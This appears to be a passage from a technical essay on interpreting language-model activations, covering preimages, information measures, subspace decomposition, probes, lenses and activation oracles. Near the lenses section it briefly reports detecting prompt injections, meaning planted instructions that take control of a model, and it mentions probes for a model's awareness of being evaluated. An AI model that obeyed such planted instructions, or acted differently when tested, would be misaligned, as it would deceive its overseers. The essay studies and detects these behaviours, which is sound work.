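They also argue that the tolerance only summarises what they have already seen. They first look at how the distances vary, then pick a value that reflects differences the later layers can probably read. If it doesn't lead to a plausible algorithm, they adjust it, and at the end they test the algorithm by patching. Patching can catch a wrong account of where the digits go, but it is less likely to catch a wrong tolerance, because replacing the hundreds digits with quite different ones has much the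 same effect whether or not the head distinguishes 6 from 7. Judging whether an algorithm is plausible also depends on the researcher's expectations. However, they used a tolerance of 0.1 for three of their four tasks, which left little room to tune the result for a particular activation.

We can avoid some of the difficulty by reporting a distance instead of a verdict. For a feature F and a query x̂, let the margin be the distance to the nearest input with a different label:

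m(F, x̂) = min { D(f(x), ẑ) : F(x) ≠ F(x̂) }.

The activation encodes F at tolerance ε exactly when ε is smaller than this margin. In the string with seven a's, the nearest sample with a different count was about 0.065 away before the first MLP and 0.158 away after it. With a tolerance of 0.05, the activation encodes the count at both sites. With 0.1 it does so only after the MLP, and with 0.2 at neither. The MLP more than doubles the margin whichever tolerance we prefer. (A margin computed from samples may be too large, since the decoder can miss a closer counterexample.)

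Luo and colleagues make a similar plot for GPT-2's name mover head 9.6. Inputs whose activations lie within a cosine distance of 0.2 from the query have a high probability of sharing the query's object, and the probability falls beyond that distance. On such a plateau, the exact tolerance makes little difference. However, they had to choose the feature before drawing the plot, so a plateau supports a particular reading without ruling out others.

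Taking a fixed number of nearest neighbours would be worse than choosing a tolerance, because the nearest ten inputs will usually have something in common, even where the differences between activations are far too small to matter. For the activation at the plus sign of 982 + 347, the first eight samples that Huang and colleagues show begin with 98 and the next two with 89, so the activation seems to encode the digits 9 and 8. But inputs with first numbers such as 180 and 402 are only 0.005 to 0.007 away, and no two inputs at this site are more than 0.0184 apart.

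### Content in bits at a tolerance

Once we have fixed the distance and the tolerance, we can also say how much an activation encodes. Suppose all N inputs are equally likely and the ε-preimage contains n of them. Someone who knows the activation to within ε then has log₂ n bits of uncertainty left out of log₂ N, and has gained log₂(N/n) bits. If the inputs aren't equally likely, we replace n/N with the total probability of the set:

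content at tolerance ε = −log₂ P(B(ẑ, ε)).

When ε is 0 and the set contains only the query, the content is −log₂ p(x̂), which averages to the entropy H(X). When the set contains every input, its probability is 1, so the content is 0 bits. Between these extremes, the content can differ from one site to another, whereas the exact mutual information is the same at every site if every site determines the whole input.

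In the counting task, the letter after the bar is equally likely to be any of 26, and its count is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 9. For the string "vzvcv|v:", the possible readings come to the following (the first row assumes that the order of the letters and the choice of the letter after the bar are random):

| What the members share | Probability of the set | Content |
|---|---|---|
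| The whole string | 1 in 114 million | 26.8 bits |
| The letter and its count | 1/26 × 1/9 = 1/234 | log₂ 26 + log₂ 9 ≈ 7.9 bits |
| The count | 1/9 | log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 bits |

The model goes from text with 26.8 bits to an answer with 3.2 bits. The content at a given tolerance can also rise between the two. In the example with seven a's, suppose the set before the MLP contains exactly the strings with seven or eight a's. Its probability is 1/26 × 2/9, so the content is 6.9 bits. After the MLP, only the strings with seven a's remain, and the content is 7.9 bits. The MLP can't have added information in the exact sense, because its output depends only on its input. It moved the activations for different counts farther apart, so a tolerance of 0.1 now separates them.

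At the colon in the second layer, the amount of information depends heavily on the tolerance ε. For one string with five m's, all the samples within 0.03 have the same count and their letter is always "m" or "t", which again gives about 6.9 bits. At 0.1, the letter varies freely and about 3.2 bits remain. Both figures are slightly too low because the samples also have roughly the same length as the query.

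We can estimate the content by drawing random inputs and counting how many fall inside the set. A few thousand draws are enough for a set with probability 1 in 234, but not for one with probability 1 in 114 million. For very small sets, we can sample from the decoder instead. If it generates x with probability q(x), we can estimate P(B(ẑ, ε)) by averaging p(x)/q(x) over its samples, counting samples outside the set as zero. If the decoder misses some kinds of inputs in the set, the estimated probability will usually be too low and the estimated content too high.

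### When a small difference matters

Conclusions about the model also depend on the assumption that its later layers can't distinguish activations within ε of each other. But later layers are more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others, whereas a single distance counts changes of the same size equally in every direction.

Suppose an activation of length 10 has a component of length 0.5 that is positive when the subject of the sentence is singular and negative when it is plural. Reversing only this component moves the activation by 1, a relative distance of 0.1, which is within the usual tolerance. But an attention head that reads only this component now receives −0.5 instead of 0.5. If its weights multiply the component by 20, the result changes from 10 to −10, which could easily make the head attend to a different word.

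The ε-preimage would contain some sentences with singular subjects and some with plural subjects. We would conclude by the usual inference that the activation doesn't encode whether the subject is singular, although a later head depends on that information.

Cosine distance makes this worse, because reversing the same component changes it by only 0.005. At a cosine tolerance of 0.1, we could reverse a component of length 2.2, more than a fifth of the vector's length, without leaving the set.

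Something like this happens in GPT-2 Small. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divided its residual stream after layer 9 (counted from zero) into 13 sets of directions, called subspaces, each at right angles to the others. They used sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32. They replaced the value in one subspace at a time with the value from a sentence in which the war began in 1701.

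One subspace accounts for about 4 percent of the variance of the activations, and so for about 4 percent of the average squared distance between two activations. Patching it lowered the probability of a valid year by 29.7 percentage points, about two thirds of the summed effects of all 13 subspaces. Patching the subspace with the most variance, about 22 percent, lowered that probability by 0.7 points.

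The opposite error can occur when two activations differ greatly in a component that no later layer uses. They are equivalent for the model but far apart by any of these distances, so the activation appears to encode more than the model can use. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the general problem as a limitation, noting that treating every dimension equally may not suit the geometry of the activations.

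If we know which attention head reads the activation, we can multiply each activation by that head's weights before measuring the distance, so that we compare only what the head reads. But a large model has hundreds or thousands of heads, and we often don't know which ones matter.

### Dividing an activation into subspaces

Xinting Huang and Michael Hahn, who also worked on InversionView, look for suitable subspaces using only recorded activations. Their method is neighbour distance minimisation.

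Many facts about a text exclude one another. If the previous token is "the", it isn't any other token. A model can therefore store all the possible previous tokens in overlapping directions without interference, because it never has to store two at once. But the previous token and the topic of the text can occur in any combination, so keeping their directions at right angles would prevent interference between them. If the model does this, the previous token and the topic each have their own subspace, which works like a variable in a program.

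We can find such subspaces by looking for axes along which activations have close neighbours. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, each independently taking one of ten values, and we record 50 activations. Along either coordinate, nearly every activation has an exact match among the other 49. If we turn the axes by 20 degrees, each new coordinate mixes the two old ones and has 100 possible values, so about 60 percent of the activations have no exact match along it.

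Huang and Hahn apply this to whole activations. They multiply each activation hₙ by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects the space without changing any lengths, and cut the result into S pieces. For each piece s of each activation n, they find the most similar piece s among the other activations, which belongs to some activation n*. They then adjust R to minimise

(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ ‖ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ − ĥₙ*⁽ˢ⁾‖, where ĥₙ = Rhₙ.

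There is also an interpretation in terms of information. The total correlation of the pieces,

C = Σₛ H(Xₛ) − H(X₁, …, X_S),

measures how much they depend on one another. Rotation doesn't change the joint entropy on the right, so C falls whenever the entropies of the separate pieces fall. Statisticians can estimate entropy from the logarithms of the distances to nearest neighbours, and shorter distances mean lower entropy. The objective uses the distances themselves, not their logarithms, so this is a motivation and not a proof.

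#### How many subspaces

The objective doesn't determine how large the pieces should be. Huang and Hahn start with small pieces of equal size, which for GPT-2 Small means 24 pieces of 32 dimensions each. After training R for a while, they estimate the mutual information between each pair of pieces and divide it by the pair's combined number of dimensions. They then merge the most dependent of the pairs whose result is above a threshold, on the grounds that more rotation won't make those pieces independent. They repeat the training and merging until no pair is above the threshold. In the four layers of GPT-2 that they studied, this left 11 to 13 subspaces.

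The first test of the method used a toy network that compresses 40 numbers into 12 and reconstructs them. The 40 numbers form two groups of 20, and at most one number in each group is active at a time. The trained network keeps the two groups in separate subspaces at right angles to each other. The method found two six-dimensional subspaces from the compressed vectors alone, each depending almost entirely on one group.

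With up to 400 numbers in four groups, the result was close to the truth but imperfect. The optimisation sometimes got stuck with two groups mixed in one subspace, and random restarts helped less as the networks grew. These tests show that the objective can find such a structure where it exists, but not that language models have it.

#### Tests on GPT-2

To find out, Huang and Hahn used five pieces of information whose place in GPT-2 Small earlier researchers had established. Four come from the circuit for sentences about Mary and John, for example the position of the repeated name. The fifth is the starting year in the sentences about wars. They patched each subspace separately and measured how concentrated the effects were with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

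G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| / (2S Σᵢ Δᵢ).

Here Δᵢ is the effect of patching subspace i. G is 0 if all the effects are equal and close to 1 if a single subspace has the whole effect. One very large subspace could achieve a high score by containing everything, so they also computed G for the effect per dimension and per unit of variance. The averages over all 15 scores are:

| How they chose the subspaces | Average Gini coefficient |
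|---|---|
| Neighbour distance minimisation | 0.71 |
| Clusters of sparse-autoencoder directions | 0.56 |
| Directions of greatest variance, two versions | 0.38 and 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| No rotation | 0.21 |

Huang and Hahn consider anything above 0.6 satisfactory. The autoencoder clusters scored higher on two of the five tests before the corrections for dimension and variance. The 0.71 is the best score from 24 settings they compared on these same tests, though they chose the clusters' setting in the same way. All but two of the 24 settings scored above 0.56, so the advantage probably doesn't depend on a lucky choice of setting. Training on activations from a different collection of texts lowered the best score to 0.61.

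#### Reading one subspace at a time

With the subspaces in place, we can compute an ε-preimage in each of them. Huang and Hahn did this without a decoder, by searching about 1.2 million recorded activations for those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85. For the word "a" in a text about software licences, the same activation gave four readings in four subspaces after layer 4:

- the current token is "a"
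- the previous token is "under"
- the position in the text is about 118
- the topic is licences or permission.

These subspaces had largely the same function for other words. The previous-token subspace also accounted for almost all of the effect in the matching patching test, with 3.60 compared to 0.03 for the next most influential subspace.

In an appendix they explain why preimages work better for a subspace than for the whole space. A member of the full activation's preimage has to match the query in every respect. Suppose one recorded activation in 1,000 has the same current token as the query, and one in 100 has roughly the same position. A database of 1.2 million then contains about 1,200 matches for the token and 12,000 for the position, but only about 12 for both if the two are independent. If the previous token also has to match, which is another one-in-1,000 chance, there will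 probably be none. The information in independent subspaces adds up in bits, so the number of matching examples shrinks exponentially with the total number of bits. The few that remain may only repeat the query's last few words, which tells us little.

Their other reason is that if an activation's component in one subspace is much longer than its component in another, the cosine similarity of the whole vectors depends almost entirely on the longer component. The samples then show only what that component encodes, even though an attention head may be reading the shorter one.

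Subspaces resolve the earlier counterexample if the component of length 0.5 has a subspace to itself. Reversing it then changes the activation in that subspace by a relative distance of 2, far outside any reasonable tolerance. If it shares a subspace with much larger components, the same problem occurs within that subspace. Since the method starts with pieces of 32 dimensions and only merges them, it can't isolate a variable that occupies just one or two dimensions. Huang and Hahn expect models to have many of these variables, such as whether a text is positive or negative.

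#### Larger models

No published circuits for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B were detailed enough to test against, so Huang and Hahn set up a conflict between a fact the model learned in training and a statement in its prompt. For example, a prompt first includes the statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and later the unfinished sentence "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". The model can complete it with "Physics", which it learned in training, or copy "Literature" from the prompt. Qwen copied about 60 percent of the time.

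They patched in activations from two altered prompts. In one, a made-up name replaces Planck's everywhere, so the model has no memorized fact to recall. In the other, the made-up name replaces only the first mention, so there is no matching claim to copy. Patching a 256-dimensional subspace of Qwen's 1,536-dimensional activations from the first prompt made the model copy every time, while patching it from the second had no effect. Another subspace, of 64 dimensions, affected copying but not memory. They found similar subspaces in Gemma. In simpler partitions, effects on copying and memory tended to occur together.

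This is good evidence that the method separates things the model also treats separately, but it doesn't establish what the subspaces encode. Huang and Hahn point out that a subspace might contain the remembered field, or only the person's identity, which a later layer uses to look the field up. They also chose the settings for each model by trying several and keeping the best.

#### What remains to choose

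Researchers who work in subspaces still have to choose a tolerance. When too few activations reached a similarity of 0.85, Huang and Hahn lowered the threshold to 0.75 or 0.7. For the position subspace, a threshold of 0.99 gave a much more exact position. They found no clear interpretation for two of the 11 subspaces after layer 4 and four of the 13 after layer 9.

The choice of distance can matter even more. In one 32-dimensional subspace after layer 8, almost all activations point in a similar direction. With cosine distance, the ε-preimage contains nearly every input, so the subspace appears to encode nothing. But patching it had the largest effect of any subspace in the test for the position of the repeated name (2.31, compared with 0.78 for the next largest). Euclidean distance or a much smaller tolerance might separate the two positions.

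## Usable information: what a reader of limited power can extract

Suppose we run a million sentences through SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function that turns any text into 256 bits. In practice no two of the sentences will share a hash, so among them a hash determines the sentence and therefore its topic. Anyone with the list can find that sentence by hashing every entry until one matches. But someone who sees only the hash and can't run this search has no better idea than before whether the sentence is about football or tax law. The ε-preimage doesn't help either, because changing a single letter changes about half the bits, and the hashes closest to a given one belong to unrelated sentences.

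An activation, like a hash, almost always identifies its whole input, so I(X;Z) = H(X). But the activation is much more useful because the next layer can extract a lot of information from it with a few multiplications and additions. Mutual information is the same in both cases, so to express this difference we have to specify who or what is reading.

### Information for a particular reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a class V of permitted readers, for example all linear classifiers. Let Y be a feature, and let f[z](y) be the probability that reader f gives to label y after seeing the activation z. The remaining uncertainty is the loss of the best reader in the class:

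H_V(Y|Z) = min E[−log₂ f[z](y)], over all f in V.

H_V(Y) is the same minimum when the readers see no activation. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z).

For example, suppose half of all sentences are about Anna and half about Omar. Without the activation, the best prediction is 50 percent for each name, which gives a loss of −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit per sentence. Suppose the best linear classifier on the activation always gives one name a probability of 0.8, and that name is correct 80 percent of the time. Its loss is 0.32 bits when that name is correct and 2.32 bits when it is not, or 0.72 bits on average. The usable information is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits, which may be less than one would expect from 80 percent accuracy.

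We can also calculate this for a single sentence. When the classifier is right, the activation provides log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 bits, and when it is wrong, log₂(0.2/0.5) = −1.32 bits. As *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out, a negative value means that the reader would have done better to ignore its input. The average over all sentences can't be negative, because Xu and colleagues require every class to include readers that ignore their input.

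If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V is narrower, processing an activation can increase its usable information about a feature but not its mutual information with that feature. In the earlier example, the activation has two coordinates, each 0 or 1, and the feature is whether they differ. The first coordinate might be 1 if the subject is plural and the second 1 if the verb is plural, so the feature is whether subject and verb disagree, as in "The dogs barks."

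A linear classifier predicting whether the subject and verb disagree in number minimises its loss by always giving a probability of 0.5, because a plural subject makes disagreement more likely if the verb is singular and less likely if it is plural. The usable information for this classifier is therefore 0 bits, although the mutual information is 1 bit.

Now let the next layer add a third coordinate, max(0, first + second − 1), which is 1 only if both subject and verb are plural. The sum

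first + second − 2 × third

is 1 if they disagree and 0 if they agree. A linear classifier can now give the right answer with a probability as close to 1 as we like, so the usable information rises to 1 bit. The mutual information is still 1 bit.

An extra layer doesn't help a reader without limits, because applying the layer and then reading the result is itself a function of the original activation, and such a reader can already use any function. A reader limited to linear classifiers can't apply the layer itself, so having it applied first can help. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with its topic before and after decryption but is far easier to classify afterwards.

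They also prove that we can estimate usable information reliably from a sample if the class of readers is simple enough. The error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of labelled examples. By contrast, mutual information between high-dimensional variables is hard to estimate.

### A lower bound from any decoder

Even a poor reader establishes something about mutual information. Let q(y|z) be the probabilities that a trained decoder gives, and p(y|z) the true ones. The decoder's expected loss is

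E[−log₂ q(y|z)] = H(Y|Z) + E[KL(p ‖ q)].

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits that it costs to predict with q instead of p. It is never negative, so the loss is at least H(Y|Z). Subtracting both from H(Y) gives

H(Y) − loss ≤ I(Y;Z).

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) uses this inequality to show that mutual information limits how far a probe can compress labels. If Y is a text's topic, and there are four equally common topics, then H(Y) = 2 bits. If a decoder has a loss of 0.5 bits on new texts, the activation carries at least 1.5 bits about the topic. The same reasoning applies to an inversion decoder, where Y is the whole text.

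The bound requires the right value for H(Y). For a topic label, we can estimate this by counting how often each label occurs, but nobody knows the exact entropy of English text. If we substitute the loss of a uniform guess, as Badger's entropy ratio does, the result can exceed the true mutual information. We must also measure the decoder's loss on new examples, since a decoder can memorise its training data.

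We can best understand a probe's loss as an estimate of usable information. A high loss doesn't establish that the information is missing, because a better decoder might find it. For features of the text itself, we also learn little about mutual information from a low loss, because an activation that identifies the text already carries all H(Y) bits.

### Probes and control tasks

A linear probe computes softmax(Wz + b), which gives a probability for each label. Training searches for the best W and b, so the probe's loss on new examples estimates H_V(Y|Z), where V is the class of linear readers. Barez and colleagues date the main wave of probing work to 2016–2019, when researchers showed that probes could extract many properties from activations, such as sentence length and syntactic categories. Most of these researchers reported accuracy instead of bits.

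High accuracy may lead us to conclude that the activations are organised by the feature, when the probe has only memorised which words go with which label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with ELMo, a language model that preceded the large transformers. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random one of these tags, which it kept wherever it appeared. "Dog" might always be an adverb, for example. The only way to learn such labels is to memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

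| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising. Selectivity also changes the comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small advantage in accuracy may exist only because the probe can identify individual words more easily there.

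*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that the random tags aren't necessarily absent from the activations. Its own method, which uses a prompt to turn the model into a probe, reached 74.48 percent on random tags. That made it the least selective probe in the study by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The objection is sound, because an activation that identifies the word also determines the word's random tag. Selectivity therefore compares how easily a probe can learn two labellings, both of which may be fully present in the activations.

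A useful control preserves any shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on activations from written chains of reasoning to predict whether patching with an activation will succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the study's controls therefore shuffles labels only among activations at the same position, so the control probe can still use that shortcut. The study scores probes and controls by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). All 50 probes scored higher than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

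Shuffling all the labels is a weaker control. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trains a probe to distinguish three states of the evidence available to a model. The probe's accuracy is between 0.69 and 0.91 across 13 models and falls to about 0.33 with shuffled labels. This rules out certain mistakes in the evaluation, such as testing on the training examples. But no probe can predict completely shuffled labels for new examples better than chance, so the accuracy would have fallen just as far if the probe had relied on text length.

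### Description length

Two probes with the same accuracy may need very different amounts of training data or numbers of parameters. If we compare only their accuracy, we may conclude that two features are equally easy to extract even though one follows a simple rule and the other requires memorising thousands of cases.

Voita and Titov measure this effort as the number of bits needed to transmit the labels. Alice has the activations and the labels, while Bob has only the activations. In one version of the method, the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks:

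1. She sends the first block, 0.1 percent of the data, without using any predictions.
2. She and Bob both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. She encodes the next block with the probe's predictions, so that a label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. They repeat the last two steps with larger and larger blocks until Bob has all the labels.

With K possible labels and t₁ examples in the first block, the total is

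L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i+1),

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. If a simple rule connects the activations with the labels, the probe finds it early and the later blocks cost little.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with this measure. They trained a probe with two hidden layers on ELMo's lowest layer, which has a fixed vector for each word, whatever the sentence. The real parts of speech took 173,000 bits to transmit and the random tags 302,000, compared with about 5.1 million for tags sent without any predictions. By this measure, the layer encodes the real tags better, even though the probe got 96.3 percent of the random tags right and only 93.7 percent of the real ones. The probe was probably less accurate on the real tags because a word like "walk" can be a noun or a verb, whereas its random tag never changes.

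Across ten versions of the probe, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. A second way of measuring description length directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, and removes units that the probe doesn't need. It left hidden layers of 33 and 49 units for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

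Usable information depends on how well the best reader in the class does, regardless of how many examples it takes to find that reader. Description length also depends on that number, and it still depends on which kind of probe Alice and Bob agree to train.

### What the probe adds to a baseline

A probe can also succeed by using information that was already easy to read from the input. To correct for this, researchers commonly train a second probe on a simpler representation, such as the word's embedding, and subtract its performance from the first probe's. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can go wrong. Suppose an activation encodes part of speech only where the word alone leaves it open, such as whether "walk" is a noun or a verb. Most words have one usual part of speech, so the probe on the embedding does better overall. The difference is then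 negative, and we would wrongly conclude that the activation contributes nothing.

Conditional probing gives the probe both vectors. With B as the baseline, it estimates

I_V(Z → Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, Z).

In practice, we train one probe on B and Z together and another on B with zeros in place of Z, then compare their losses. The difference measures what the activation adds to B, and information that only B contains does not lower it.

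The two methods can give different estimates of how much information is lost in deeper layers. For parts of speech in ELMo, subtraction gives 0.20 bits in the first layer and 0.16 in the second, a loss of a fifth. Conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20 bits, a loss of about a tenth. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer, information about parts of speech appears to decay in the later layers when measured by subtraction. Hewitt and colleagues found that only the information already in the embedding decays this way, while information from context remains available much deeper into the network. For named entities and sentiment, both methods showed the same trend.

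The baseline is especially important for the more abstract features that researchers now study. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses probes to distinguish test prompts from ordinary use. The probes reach an AUROC of at least 0.7, whereas random directions stay near 0.5 at every layer of all six models. But the test prompts came from the MASK benchmark and the ordinary ones from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and the two sets also differ in style and subject matter. A direction that responds to style would also beat a random one, so this control doesn't establish whether the probes detect testing itself.

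*Represented but misread* (2026) sets a higher standard for probes that detect a text's authorship by comparing them with classifiers trained on four kinds of input: short sequences of characters, single words and word pairs, 14 surface statistics such as sentence length, and the text's average embedding. If a probe clearly beats all four classifiers, the network has probably made something about the author easier to read than it was in the text. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) compares its probes with the probabilities the model assigns to sentences. This is a sensible baseline because ungrammatical sentences tend to be improbable.

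### Untrained networks

Even a probe that beats the embeddings doesn't prove that the model learned to compute the feature. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained embeddings and replaced all the weights above them with random ones. These are the accuracies of the same kind of probe on the embeddings, on the first random layer and on the first trained layer:

| Feature | Embeddings | Random layer | Trained layer |
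|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
| Type of phrase | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 |

For parts of speech and grammatical relations, a layer with random weights achieves about two thirds of the trained layer's improvement over the embeddings. The random layer mixes in information about the neighbouring words, and the probe learns to use it. For phrase types, most of the improvement depends on training. The gap for parts of speech is larger when measured by description length, which is 294,000 bits for the random layer and 192,000 for the trained one.

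*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making this comparison a routine statistical test. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent activity that predicted the people's emotions. Similarly, a BERT model with random weights has learned nothing about language, but a simple probe on its activations for 300 film reviews predicted better than chance whether a review was positive. Some findings of this kind disappear, and others become considerably smaller, when the baseline is a randomised network instead of chance.

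Randomising all the weights is a fairly lenient test, because almost any training would make a difference. The paper also suggests randomising one block of the network at a time, or using checkpoints from partway through training, which would show more precisely where and when a feature becomes easy to read.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Unlike probes, the logit lens and the tuned lens don't need labelled examples, because they decode activations into the model's own output vocabulary.

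The logit lens treats an activation h from some layer as if it were the last one:

LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) W_U.

The model uses the matrix W_U to turn its final vector into a score for every token. Since each layer adds its output to the residual stream, applying W_U to an earlier layer's vector amounts to assuming that the remaining layers add nothing. This class of readers contains only W_U, so no separate reader has to be trained.

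The logit lens works reasonably well for GPT-2 but not for many other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens often gave the highest score to the current input token rather than a plausible next one. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it also consistently favoured some tokens over others. For most layers, its average predictions differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, compared with 0.0068 bits between the average predictions of a small and a very large Pythia model.

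One cause is that the remaining layers don't add zero on average, so the final step receives vectors unlike those it normally handles. Another is that different layers may represent the same feature in different directions. The tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b).

Training adjusts A and b to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction. Because the target isn't the word that actually follows, training does little to reward the lens for learning anything about language that the model hasn't learned. Belrose and colleagues found that this lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better in every family of models they tried.

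#### What the lenses miss

Both lenses show an activation only as a list of possible next tokens, so they miss much of what a layer writes for later components to use. This is probably why the logit lens revealed so little about the GPT-2 heads that act only through other heads, even though the ε-preimages of these indirect heads were mostly easy to interpret.

Training can also make the lens hide a model's intermediate steps. Suppose a model completes "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is" by working out "Texas" and then "Austin". A tuned lens on the middle layers scores better if it learns to turn the vector for Texas directly into "Austin". *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) mentions this tendency to "skip ahead", which was reported earlier in work on another method, the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens needs no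 training and decodes how small changes to an activation would affect the output on average.

Finding intermediate steps with a lens doesn't necessarily show how a model uses them. Researchers had used the logit lens to find the intermediate results of arithmetic problems in the vectors of CODI, a model trained to reason without writing its steps down, and concluded that it uses these vectors as a scratchpad. But Aswal and colleagues found such results even more often in a control model that doesn't feed its vectors back in as input.

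#### Lenses throughout a large model

A tuned lens for a model with vectors of width d needs a d × d matrix for every site, which is expensive for large models. Pettyjohn and colleagues' method, OmniLens, replaces it with

A = I + (α/r) PQ,

where I is the identity matrix, P is a d × r matrix, Q is an r × d matrix, and α is a fixed scale. With d = 4,096 and r = 64, this takes about 3 percent as many parameters. They trained 482 such lenses for Llama-3.3-70B. These cover six sites in every layer, including attention and MLP outputs, whereas the original tuned lens covers only the residual stream.

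The lenses that need less compute approximate a full tuned lens well mainly in the later layers. On GPT-2 Small, their most likely token matched the full lens's 88.8 percent of the time in the last layer, but only 56.7 percent in the first.

Decoded predictions are useful for detecting prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to take control of a model. Pettyjohn and colleagues recorded how these predictions change from layer to layer on clean prompts, then looked for prompts that deviate from that pattern. On five tasks where the original tuned lens had been nearly perfect, the average AUROC was 0.997. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, the AUROC was 0.80 for the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.68 for the logit lens.

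They also used the lenses to look for toxic language, then intervened at the same sites to remove it. In a model with 8 billion parameters, removal tended to work less well at the types of site where toxicity was more visible (rank correlation −0.43). However, the correlation covers only six types of site, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Probes compared with preimages

A probe tests one feature, chosen in advance, across many inputs, whereas reading the inputs in a single activation's ε-preimage can suggest features nobody had thought of, such as the pairs of tens digits that add up to 9 in the addition model.

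The two methods can also give different results for the same feature. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one for the subject and one for the verb, each equal to 1 for plural and 0 for singular. All the inputs with activations close to (1, 0) have a plural subject and a singular verb, so the ε-preimage shows that the activation encodes whether the subject and verb disagree in number, although a linear probe extracts 0 bits about this.

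The opposite happens if a feature affects only a small part of a long vector, like the short component that distinguished singular from plural subjects in the earlier example. The feature appears to be missing from the ε-preimage, but a linear probe can learn to read it perfectly by ignoring every other direction.

The feature consistency rate is easier to compare with a probe because it is effectively the accuracy of a reader that picks a random input with activations near the query's and guesses that the query has the same label. This reader weights all directions equally, while a linear probe learns from labelled examples which directions matter. If the reader instead gave each label a probability based on how common it is among the neighbours, excluding the query, we could compare its loss in bits directly with the probe's.

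It often makes sense to use preimages first and then a probe. For example, Luo and colleagues' samples suggested that head 9.3 of GPT-2 might encode the object being given. To test whether it generally does, we could train a probe on sentences with many different objects and compare it with the same probe trained on a GPT-2 with random weights.

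## Descriptions of activations in words, and whether they tell more than the input

A probe tests one feature that a researcher has to choose in advance, and a researcher who samples an ε-preimage still has to work out what its members have in common. A verbaliser, which describes an activation's content in words, could remove the need for both steps. But language models can write fluently about almost anything, so a convincing description may not be based on the activation.

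### From patching to trained readers

The earliest verbalisers needed no training. Patchscopes and SelfIE both insert the activation into a prompt for an existing model, and the results can depend heavily on the prompt's wording.

Pan and colleagues instead trained a model, the verbaliser, to answer open-ended questions about activations, a task called LatentQA. Training requires questions with known answers, which they got from conversations where the assistant followed an instruction, such as to act like a pirate. The verbaliser receives activations from these conversations and learns to answer questions like "What is the assistant's tone?"

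### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers on much more varied data, with the aim of answering any question about any activation. A prompt to one of their oracles might be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where each question mark holds a place for one activation. In an early layer, they add the recorded activation v to the oracle's own vector h at that place:

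h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, so the oracle can take activations from different layers, or even the difference between two activations.

The training data consist of about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about the assistant's instructions, from Pan and colleagues' data
- seven classification datasets, rewritten as yes-or-no questions about a text
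- context prediction, in which the oracle receives activations from 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and has to generate the tokens that came just before or after them.

In each case, the oracle learns to produce the known answer through ordinary supervised training. Context prediction needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. On Qwen3-8B, an oracle trained on a mixture that included context prediction did better on most tests than one trained on an equally large mixture without it.

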